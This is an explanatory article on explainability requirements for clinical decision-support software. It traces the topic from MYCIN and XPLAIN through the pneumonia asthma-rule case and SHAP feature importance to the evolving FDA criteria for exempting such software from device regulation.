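# Explainability requirements for clinical decision-support software and the regulation of opaque machine-learning models

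## Opaque models and two kinds of explanation

Clinical decision-support software gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Its forms include alerts and reminders, order sets for particular conditions, summaries of patient data and diagnostic support, according to the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Older products mostly apply rules that experts wrote down. Many newer ones use machine learning. Developers give a program the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, and the program adjusts the parameters of a mathematical function until its outputs fit those outcomes.

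One such product, used in Copenhagen's emergency call centre, analyses calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a likely cardiac arrest. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) reports that dispatchers recognise about 75% of cardiac arrests without help, and that the software recognised more of them, and sooner, when tested on past calls. In a randomised trial, however, dispatchers with the software did not recognise significantly more cases than those without it. They rarely acted on the alerts. Many alerts were false, and none came with a reason or a level of confidence, so dispatchers could not easily judge whether to believe them. An explanation might have helped, but it is less clear what kind they needed.

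### Opaque and interpretable models

An opaque model, more often called a "black box", turns inputs into an output in a way a person cannot follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives two causes of opacity. The function may be too complicated for any human to understand, as deep neural networks tend to be, or a company may keep it secret, in which case even a quite simple formula can be opaque to the hospital that buys it.

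An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. Examples include a short decision tree and a score that adds up points for factors such as age and blood pressure. The model is its own explanation, though the reader may need some statistics to understand it.

Developers who want to keep an opaque model can add a post-hoc explanation, which a second method computes after the model has produced its output. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) describes the typical method, which fits a simple model to the opaque model's predictions rather than to the original patient data. The opaque model still makes the predictions, and the simple model only approximates them, often only for cases similar to the one being explained.

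Rudin objects that the imitation has to be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the opaque model everywhere, nobody would need the opaque model. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user does not know which 10% of cases it gets wrong. An imitation can also match the model's outputs closely and still misrepresent how the model works. In Rudin's example from criminal justice, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Its predictions correlate with race, so an imitation could reproduce them fairly well with a rule about race, which the model never used as an input. Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that a network relied on, can look essentially the same for different labels, as Rudin shows with one picture's maps supporting "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) still finds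 that post-hoc methods are unstable, have limited fidelity and lack sufficient clinical validation.

The usual reason for accepting opaque models is the belief that they are more accurate. Rudin disputes this for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of laboratory results, where simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Babic and colleagues agree about such data but argue that images and genetic sequences are different, and that a rule against hard-to-explain models could reduce accuracy there.

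### Three questions about a recommendation

Suppose decision-support software recommends that a doctor send a patient home. The doctor might want to know which inputs drove this output, how the developers built and tested the model, or why going home is right for this patient. People tend to call any of these answers an "explanation", which causes much of the confusion in this field.

A behaviour explanation describes what the model did, such as which inputs moved its output and by how much. A clinical justification gives the medical reasons and evidence for why the recommended action is right for this patient. Doctors and engineers were already arguing over this distinction in the days of early expert systems, before modern machine learning. Facts about how a model was built and tested are neither, though they can support a justification, since a good trial in similar patients is a reason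 to follow the advice.

Official definitions mostly concern the model's behaviour. The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, written jointly with the agency's Canadian and British counterparts, defines "logic" as information about how an output was reached or the basis for a decision or action, and "explainability" as the degree to which a person can understand that logic. It lists training data, test data and clinical studies separately, as further information worth disclosing. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US standards institute, uses transparency for "what happened", explainability for "how" and interpretability for "why". All three concern the system's own decision, although interpretability also covers the decision's meaning or context for the user. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2026), another review,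 also refers to how and why a model produces an output. A developer could satisfy wording like this by listing influential inputs, without addressing whether the patient should go home.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a pneumonia project from the mid-1990s that showed how much the two kinds of explanation can differ. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the competing programs produced readable rules, including one that assigned patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients.

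Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. Yet in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana recalls that when the researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death, the doctors thought it over and judged it probably a true pattern in the data. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than average.

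If the hospital uses the rule as intended, to decide whom to admit, the model rates an asthmatic patient as low risk and the hospital sends her home without the care that had kept the death rate down. The prediction held only while doctors kept treating asthmatics as emergencies, but the model was meant to change whom they admitted. "Her predicted risk is low because she has asthma" is a correct behaviour explanation and an accurate description of the hospital's records, but it is false as a clinical justification for sending her home, and acting on it could kill her.

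The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. The team still left the networks out of the planned clinical use. It knew ways to repair the asthma problem, such as removing that input, but it could not look for similar problems in the networks. For example, they might have learned that pregnancy was protective because pregnant women also received aggressive treatment. In logistic regression, the effect of asthma was a single weight, which anyone could change.

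Caruana and colleagues later returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients and trained an interpretable model that adds up a separate risk curve for each of 46 inputs and ten terms for pairs of inputs. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. The first project had missed these two patterns, and the researchers suspect that early and aggressive care is again the cause. An expert can delete such a term or redraw its curve by hand. On these data, the model performed slightly better than a random forest, a much less readable method, with an AUC of 0.857 compared with 0.846.

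The case is evidence both for and against behaviour explanations. Because the rule was readable, people who knew enough medicine could spot a dangerous pattern and object to it. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi would use explanations in much the same way, to audit and monitor a system and catch its flaws. But the medical knowledge came from the doctors, and where medicine has no ready answer, readers of even a fully readable model have to guess whether a pattern is real. For example, the curve for age jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues could suggest causes, including retirement and a change in how doctors treat the very old, but could not say whether either jump was real. They write that their models explain their own predictions accurately but still rest on correlation.

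### A feature-importance score, worked through

An opaque model has no such curve to inspect, so developers often compute feature importance, a score for how much each input influenced the output, in one case or overall. One widely used method borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that several existing techniques share one underlying form and proposed a common measure, SHAP. The calculation starts from the base value, the model's average output when nothing is known about the patient. It then reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each changes the expected output. Because the change can depend on the order, the method averages over all orders.

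In an invented example, a pneumonia score has two yes-or-no inputs, fast breathing and asthma. It puts the risk of death at 4% for patients who breathe normally, with or without asthma, 24% for patients with fast breathing but no asthma, and 8% for patients with both. If each of these four groups contains a quarter of all patients, the average score, or base value, is (4 + 4 + 24 + 8) / 4 = 10%. The average is 16% among fast breathers and 6% among asthmatics. A patient who arrives with both fast breathing and asthma scores 8%.

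| Order of revealing the inputs | Effect of fast breathing | Effect of asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Fast breathing, then asthma | 10 → 16: +6 | 16 → 8: −8 |
| Asthma, then fast breathing | 6 → 8: +2 | 10 → 6: −4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +4 | −6 |

The two values add up to −2, which is exactly the distance from the base value of 10% to this patient's 8%. For M inputs the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

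where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and f(S) is the expected output for someone who knows only the inputs in S. With two inputs both weights are one half. With the 46 inputs of the pneumonia data there are about 35 trillion sets to go through for each input, so in practice software estimates the values. It often does so by assuming that the inputs vary independently, which diseases and vital signs generally do not.

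The table shows a clinician that this patient's score is a little below average, and that asthma lowered it by more than fast breathing raised it. If the patient has never had asthma, the clinician has found an error in the record and can discard the 8%. But the −6 does not show whether asthma protects anyone or whether the patient would survive at home. It also does not show what the model would output for the same patient without asthma, which is 24%, or 16 points higher. The Shapley value differs from that gap because it averages over orders and starts from what is typical of all patients. The arithmetic here is exact, so Rudin's complaint about unfaithful explanations does not apply, but the result is still no reason to send a patient home. Amann and colleagues warn that clinicians may wrongly read causes into explanations of this kind.

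### Testing in place of explaining

Babic and colleagues think that post-hoc explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of having grasped the model, and that regulators should focus instead on well-designed clinical trials of how a device performs in its users' hands. Doctors already prescribe some drugs, such as paracetamol and metformin, because they help patients, although nobody fully knows how they work.

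Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus or trend towards one. Critics they quote reply that results for a drug carry over to new settings better than results for a model. One model for detecting eye disease outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images from a poorly lit Thai hospital. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a clinician can catch much of this without an explanation of the output, by comparing the patient with the people in the training data. This seems right, but it doesn't help with a patient who differs from the training population in some way that nobody recorded. The clinician then needs medical reasons, which neither a trial average nor a list of influential inputs supplies. Babic and colleagues make an exception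 for rationing. If predictions decide who gets a scarce dialysis machine, they would prefer an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate.

### Medical devices and automation bias

Whether a developer has to produce such evidence depends largely on whether the product is device software, meaning software that the law treats as a medical device. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the route to market in the United States depends on risk. Most makers of moderate-risk products show that theirs is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, while high-risk products need full premarket approval. The European Union requires a quality management system and a clinical evaluation, and an outside body reviews products above the lowest risk class. Developers whose software falls outside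 the definition avoid the time and expense of meeting these requirements. In the United States, explanation affects device status because part of the legal test is whether the clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation. Device status does not guarantee thorough testing. The FDA had authorised 1,016 AI devices by October 2024, and Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that about 43% of the AI devices it has authorised lack clinical validation data.

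Regulators also have to account for automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) divides it into errors of commission, where the clinician follows bad advice despite having contrary information, and errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The product was a simulation with a high error rate, so these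 figures do not carry over directly to hospital practice.

Explanations can make this worse, even though they give the clinician something to check. Babic and colleagues argue that a simple and plausible rationale leads to overconfidence. Amann and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people can be less likely to notice a model's errors when the model is transparent, possibly because they have too much information to process. The doctors who recognised the reason for the asthma rule considered it in a project meeting, with no patient waiting.

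## MYCIN and the first complaints about computer explanations in medicine

Doctors and engineers first complained about computer explanations in response to MYCIN, a transparent program. Researchers at Stanford University built it in the 1970s to advise doctors on which organism was causing an infection and which antibiotics to prescribe. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from specialists, and it could print any of its rules in English. Scott, Clancey and colleagues write in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that the team planned for explanations from the start, to make the program's decisions "acceptable, justifiable, and instructive".

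### WHY and HOW

A MYCIN rule links conditions to a conclusion and gives the conclusion a certainty factor, where 1.0 means definite. For example, if an organism is round and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. These numbers are not probabilities and need not add up to 1. In one consultation the program rated the same organism 0.74 for *E. coli* and 0.7 for *Bacteroides*.

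The program worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it checked the conditions of the rules whose conclusions concerned identity. If the data did not yet show whether a condition held, determining that became a new goal with its own rules, and where there were no rules, the program prompted the doctor for the answer. It recorded every goal it pursued and every rule it tried, and generated its explanations from that record.

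Scott and colleagues print a consultation in which the doctor types WHY in response to a MYCIN question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The program displays its reason, which is that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the infection also began outside hospital, Rule 037 gives strongly suggestive evidence that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. Typing WHY again moves one step up the chain of reasoning and shows that Rule 003 uses the category to identify the organism. The doctor can move back down the chain by typing HOW, which shows that MYCIN used Rule 027 to establish the point about oxygen and that the doctor supplied the staining result in question 11.

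MYCIN's explanations are behaviour explanations, and unusually good ones, because they displayed the rules the program had actually used rather than an imitation of them. But its WHY command had a narrow meaning. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) gives the program's internal translation: which rule needs this information, and what does that rule draw a conclusion about? Randall Davis, who developed the facility, had already pointed out that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer "why" in any other sense.

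### What doctors wanted

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about computer consultation systems. Shortliffe was one of MYCIN's designers. Of these physicians, 85 had registered for a medical computing course at Stanford in August 1980. The other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated local doctors, 41% of the 149 who were mailed the questionnaire. The physicians rated 15 statements about what such a system should be able to do, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

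| A consultation system should ... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

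Explanation ranked first among the questionnaire's 15 statements. This does not show that doctors cared more about explanation than accuracy, because both statements about accuracy demanded perfection, which doctors do not expect of human consultants either. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would accept a system as good as a human expert, provided it could also explain itself and was easy to work with. They predicted that systems without these abilities would probably fail in the clinic, however accurate their advice. The survey is weak support for that prediction because it collected opinions and did not observe doctors using a real system.

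The sample was also narrow. Teach and Shortliffe concede in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty from a group with such strong academic ties, although they write in their recommendations that there is no reason to expect very different results from a national survey. Half of the course participants filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. Their demands had risen from an average of 0.44 to 0.72, but the order of importance had not changed.

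Teach and Shortliffe did not ask the doctors they surveyed what kind of explanation they had in mind. They recommended that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". MYCIN's displays were understandable, at least to someone who knew the medicine, but it is less clear whether they justified its advice. Persuasiveness is also a risky goal, because clinicians readily follow plausible but wrong advice.

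### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975, and by April he had written an essay about a single rule he could not understand. As Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls, he knew what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct. In his 1982 paper the rule is that if the patient is less than 8 years old, the doctor should not prescribe tetracycline, a common antibiotic. (His later recollection puts the age at 7.)

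MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to children because the drug binds to minerals, settles in their developing bones and teeth, and can blacken the permanent teeth. The program could display the rule and show that the rule had excluded the drug for a particular child, but it held no record of these effects.

The gap became a practical problem when Clancey built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students using MYCIN's rules. MYCIN had done well in several formal evaluations, so its rules seemed like good teaching material. Clancey writes that it was "completely surprising" how little the explanation facility could help a student.

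A rule's justification matters to practising doctors too. Clancey notes that an expert can break a rule in a difficult case because he can reason about its justification. A doctor who knows that the danger is stained teeth can weigh it against a severe infection that other drugs have failed to cure, while one who has only the rule has no basis for deciding whether to follow it.

The specialists did not leave the reasons out through carelessness. When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally thought through. The process by which tetracycline stains teeth is the same in every child, so neither a doctor nor a program has to work through it to give the right advice.

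It is also hard to say how much of the path an explanation should include. Anyone who keeps asking why tetracycline harms teeth soon arrives at the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey answers that an explanation satisfies people when it connects to something they already accept, such as the idea that doctors avoid drugs with unpleasant effects on the body. But a false explanation can also satisfy people. Medical students learned that "bacteria eat glucose" to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Research has discredited this account, though it still works as a memory aid. A clinical justification therefore has to be supported by evidence as well as convincing to the listener.

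Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. For example, it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because it tried rules in numerical order. The order of conditions within a rule often did reflect a deliberate strategy, but the program did not record that strategy.

Clancey showed that people could fill some of these gaps. He describes a program that restated the information used in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. Its explanation for a rule linking alcoholism to one type of bacterium was that alcoholism allows organisms from the mouth and throat to reach the lungs and leaves the patient more susceptible to infection. But by 1993, Clancey no longer thought of a justification as an objective record of why a rule is correct. He writes that people can produce any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances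 change, and that it would be more useful to record what was wrong with the previous version of the rule when it was used.

### A digitalis adviser that kept its reasons

William Swartout found the same gap in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is difficult to prescribe because the helpful dose is close to the poisonous one. In spring 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) reports that one of them asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to answer himself, because the program could not explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

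The program's explanations were English translations of its own code. In one of them, if the patient's blood calcium was above 10, the program set the "factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75 and added hypercalcemia to its "reasons of reduction". A doctor who asked why the program needed the calcium level learned only that it was checking for sensitivity due to calcium, as a step towards beginning therapy. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The original programmers knew why calcium mattered, but they left the reason out because the program could run correctly without it.

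Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, solved this by having a second program write the adviser and keep a record of how it did so. The program writer had two sources of medical knowledge, both prepared by people:

- A model of causes and effects. Low potassium and high calcium each make parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. Too much digitalis has the same effect.
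- A set of general principles for treatment. One of them is that if a finding can cause a danger that the drug also causes, and the patient has that finding, the dose should be lower.

To apply this principle, the program writer searched the model for every finding that matched it. It found high calcium and low potassium, wrote a dose-reduction step for each, and saved the facts it had matched. When a doctor later asked why the adviser needed the potassium level, XPLAIN used those facts to explain in English that low potassium and digitalis both make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely, so a patient with low potassium should get less of the drug. This explanation justifies the step clinically and accurately describes how that part of the program was produced.

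Writing down the medical knowledge also exposed a mistake. The old adviser program assumed that myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, made patients more sensitive to digitalis. That assumption did not fit the new principle, so Swartout and his colleagues went back to the medical literature. They found that myxedema makes the kidneys remove digitalis more slowly, so the drug builds up, and that the program should account for the disease in a different calculation.

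XPLAIN could justify lowering a dose, but not the exact size of the reduction. In one example, a patient has a calcium level of 13, above the threshold of 11, and the program multiplies the dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20. Its model of causes and effects contained no numerical weights, so the developer had to supply any that were needed. XPLAIN also could not show doctors how much a recommendation mattered. Swartout describes advice that, if followed to the letter, would mean waking a patient at two in the morning for a dose that could safely be given a few hours earlier.

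The method depends on people having written down the relevant medicine before the program exists. Swartout considered the reverse, analysing a finished program to recover the principles behind it. He concluded that the analyser would need about as much written knowledge as XPLAIN did, and that it might be able to interpret the same code in more than one way.

A model trained on patient records is even harder to explain. MYCIN did not contain the reason for its tetracycline rule, but the reason was known in medicine, so someone could look it up and add it. Training does not derive a neural network's parameters from medical principles, so there is no chain of medical reasoning to record. The asthma rule, for instance, was based only on death rates. Developers can still attach a medical argument to a trained model's recommendation, but someone has to check that argument separately. Even if it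 is correct, it may have little to do with why the model made the recommendation.

### "Competent human intervention"

While these researchers worked on explanations, the FDA was deciding which medical programs to regulate. It issued a draft policy in 1987 and restated it in a second draft in 1989. *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* lists the products that the 1987 draft exempted from registration, listing and notification before sale. They were general-purpose products, programs that licensed practitioners made for their own practice, products for teaching and non-clinical research, and products that allowed competent human intervention.

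The last exemption covered expert systems. *Genetic database software as medical devices* quotes the requirement that the software be intended to involve "competent human intervention before any impact on human health occurs". The draft's example was a situation where clinicians can use their judgment and experience to check and interpret the output. MYCIN would seem to qualify, because a doctor read its advice before anyone gave the patient a drug, and an opaque model might qualify on the same grounds. The wording relied on the clinician's competence and did not require the software to provide anything that would help the clinician check its output.

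By 1996 FDA officials thought new technology was undermining the exemption, according to Washington Technology's *FDA Considers Software Regulation* (1996). Chuck Furfine, of the agency's science and technology office, gave the example of a machine that might automatically administer drugs when a patient's condition changed. Such a machine would fall outside the exemption anyway, because it leaves the clinician out. It is harder to decide how to treat software that keeps the clinician involved but gives her no good way to judge its advice. Dee Simons of the Health Industry Manufacturers Association feared that new rules could affect the introduction of programs that suggest remedies for patients' symptoms.

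The FDA withdrew the draft policy in 2005 without ever finalizing it. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019) explains that medical software had multiplied and become more complex since 1989, and that the draft did not adequately address all the issues this raised. The agency also removed the draft from its website, which left companies "somewhat in the dark" about when software counted as a device, according to BNA Medical Devices Law & Industry Report's *New FDA Draft Guidance Sheds Light On Regulation of 'Mobile Medical Apps'*. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 revived the idea of relying on a competent clinician, but added the condition that she can independently review the basis of the software's recommendations.

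## The US test for keeping decision-support software outside device regulation

The Cures Act became law in December 2016 and took five kinds of software out of the legal definition of a medical device. One of them is clinical decision support, which section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act now covers. A developer whose software qualifies can sell it without FDA review. In shortened form, the developer must intend the software:

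1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor;
2. to display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical studies and guidelines;
3. to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
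4. to enable that professional "to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The software must meet all four criteria. Even then, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring it back under device regulation after finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

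The first two criteria concern the software's input data. Under the FDA's 2026 guidance, a single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. The agency accepts that the two lie on a continuum. Brendan O'Leary of the FDA gave a rule of thumb at an agency webinar in October 2022. One clinician might tell another in the hallway that a patient's blood pressure is rising, but they would not normally go through hundreds of readings. Explanation can therefore change the legal status only of software that works from the sort of information clinicians exchange about a patient. Software that interprets scans or heart tracings remains a device however well its developer explains it.

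Software fails the third criterion if it advises patients or, as the FDA reads the criterion, if it is meant to replace or direct the professional's judgment. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2019) called the fourth criterion, which concerns explanation, the most challenging to interpret, and the FDA has published four versions of its interpretation.

### The drafts and the 2022 guidance

The first draft, the FDA's *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017), was the strictest about explanation. A clinician had to be able to reach the same recommendation from public sources she could understand, without relying primarily on the software. A program like MYCIN would have had to cite the medical literature behind its tetracycline rule as well as display the rule. Software that applied published guidelines could meet this standard, but software that used an undisclosed algorithm to predict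 which class of blood pressure drug would work best for a patient remained a device. Any neural network whose output a clinician could not reproduce from public sources presumably remained a device too.

An industry critic quoted by MedCity News, apparently speaking about this draft, had hoped the FDA would regulate high-risk software and leave low-risk software alone. The critic was alarmed by the agency's conclusions about machine learning.

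The second draft, from September 2019, changed both points. Lenz (2019), in *FDA Issues a Second Draft Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software*, explains that the draft used an international framework that ranks software by how serious the patient's condition is and how directly the output drives care. Machine learning could qualify if the clinician could use the same inputs and basis to confirm the output independently. Morgan Lewis' *FDA Goes Back to the Drawing Board on Clinical Decision Support Software* quotes the draft's condition that the developer explain the algorithm's "logic and inputs" and make them available to the clinician.

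In draft guidance, the FDA proposed not to enforce device requirements for software used for non-serious conditions, even if nobody could review the basis for its recommendations. Arnall Golden Gregory's *A Very Fine Line* lists one of the draft's examples, an unexplained machine-learning algorithm that uses blood tests and weight to alert clinicians to possible cholesterol problems.

The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Comments FDA's Draft Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* argued that a list of inputs was not enough for machine learning and that the fourth criterion should require a detailed description of the data sources, models and other core components. Such a description would help an expert audit the product, but it is less clear how a doctor would use it during an appointment.

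The FDA (2022) issued its final guidance that September and dropped both the risk framework and the proposed leniency. Because of concerns about automation bias, it also added two considerations to its interpretation of the third criterion: the level of automation and the time available for the decision. The agency argued that a clinician is more likely to accept a single answer than one item from a list, and has no time to consider anything else when a decision is urgent. Software that gave a risk score for a specific disease now failed the third criterion.

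Lawyers objected strongly to the final guidance. Goodwin (2022) wrote that the FDA had significantly expanded its reading of the third criterion, and Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* warned that various types of software that had seemed eligible under the 2019 draft no longer qualified. *The Incredible Shrinking Exemption* (Baumhardt, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) made the same complaint. The critics had a reasonable textual case, because the statute's four criteria mention neither time pressure nor the number of options. According to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, Senator Bill Cassidy complained in April 2024 that the guidance departed unacceptably from the Cures Act.

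O'Leary had already answered for the FDA at the 2022 webinar that no product became a device because of the guidance, since the Cures Act had been in force since 2016 and the guidance was consistent with how the agency had applied it. This does not help a developer who had planned around the 2019 draft. O'Leary also stressed that even deep neural networks can meet the criteria for exclusion.

### What the 2026 guidance asks developers to disclose

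The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 without first publishing a draft. It reissued the document on 29 January to delete leftover wording about time-critical decisions. The guidance is not binding, and developers may take another approach if it enables independent review. To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the intended use, including which professionals should use the software and for which patients;
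- the required inputs, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality the data must have;
- a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. This covers the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies, so that a clinician can judge whether the data represent her patients and where performance is untested or highly variable;
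- patient-specific information and other "knowns/unknowns", such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values, which should appear in the output itself.

A developer could write the first three items once and put them in a manual, because they stay the same from one patient to the next. The last item has to change with the patient. For example, if a kidney test is missing from the record and the software fills in a typical value, the doctor needs to know before she accepts a drug dose that depends on kidney function.

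The guidance lists "AI/ML techniques" as a possible general approach, alongside expert panels, statistical modelling and meta-analysis of clinical studies. Its recommendations apply regardless of how complex the software is or whether it is proprietary, so opacity alone does not disqualify a model.

A change in the FDA's wording may make it easier for an opaque model to qualify. In 2022 the FDA recommended a summary of the "logic or methods" behind the software's recommendations. In 2026 it recommends a summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic or methods. The developer of a neural network can truthfully describe the general approach in a sentence, but cannot write out the logic in a form that a doctor could follow. At a March 2026 town hall, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the agency's Danielle Faruq said the FDA's recommendations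 had not fundamentally changed. The guidance still states that a clear view of how the logic was applied to the patient will help the clinician, for instance one that matches the patient's data to the criteria in a practice guideline.

The new version also warns against information overload. It advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available as appropriate. This is sensible, given the evidence that people can be worse at noticing a model's errors when they see more of its workings. A longer disclosure is therefore not necessarily better, so someone has to check whether clinicians can use it.

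The guidance leaves usability testing mostly to developers, who "may need to perform" it in some cases. When asked at the town hall what usability evidence would be appropriate, Aneesh Deoras of the FDA said the agency had no specific recommendations but might request information on such testing if it doubted that a product met the criterion. A developer could therefore follow every disclosure recommendation without ever checking whether clinicians notice when the software is wrong.

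### Decisions with no time for review

Software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" fails the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. The FDA also considers automation bias worse in urgent situations. The software fails however good the explanation is, so a simple points score would fail just as a neural network would if a doctor had to act on it immediately. Software that fails can still be sold, but the FDA can require evidence that the device is safe and effective.

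The FDA's 2022 guidance counted time pressure against software under both the third and fourth criteria, while the 2026 version does so only under the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the overall approach is the same and that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

At the 2022 webinar, Mark Sendak of Duke suggested that a developer could make an algorithm predict further ahead, so that the clinician had time to read the relevant literature before acting. He asked whether the FDA had a specific number of hours or days in mind. O'Leary answered that the policy has no single cutoff, because the answer depends on the condition, the place in the health system and other factors.

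The 2026 examples only partly clarify what counts as time-critical. An alarm for sepsis or stroke counts, which is easy to accept. Software that uses daily readings such as heart rate and blood pressure to predict whether a heart failure patient will need hospital admission also counts. Yet the examples of software that can escape device regulation include a program that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several options for intravenous fluids, provided it meets the fourth criterion. Many doctors would probably consider the choice of fluids at least as urgent as a forecast of hospital admission.

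Deoras said in 2026 that neither an acute care setting nor use in intensive care by itself makes software a device. A prediction of harm within 24 hours may or may not fail the fourth criterion. The FDA's position is defensible, because a fixed number of hours would suit some diseases badly and encourage developers to design around it. But a developer with a borderline product cannot tell from the guidance whether it is a device, and has to ask the agency.

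### A single recommendation

Under the third criterion, the FDA expects software to offer options. A list of treatments passes, whether or not it is in order of priority, but a specific diagnosis or treatment directive fails. At the 2022 webinar, a lawyer asked whether advice to do nothing would count as an option. Jessica Paulsen of the FDA thought that such advice, on its own, sounded like a single specific output.

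The 2026 guidance relaxes the consequence of failing. If only one option is clinically appropriate, and the software meets all the other criteria, the FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion. The software is still legally a device, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements. This policy excuses failure of the third criterion only. The guidance shows the limits by pairing examples, and in three of the pairs the second product fails because of time pressure:

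| Enforcement discretion | Continued FDA oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |

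Risk scores gained the most from the change. In 2022 they failed the third criterion, although under a separate policy the FDA already chose not to regulate simple calculators in routine clinical use. Deoras confirmed in 2026 that a product that gives a single risk score can now benefit from enforcement discretion where a single score is clinically appropriate.

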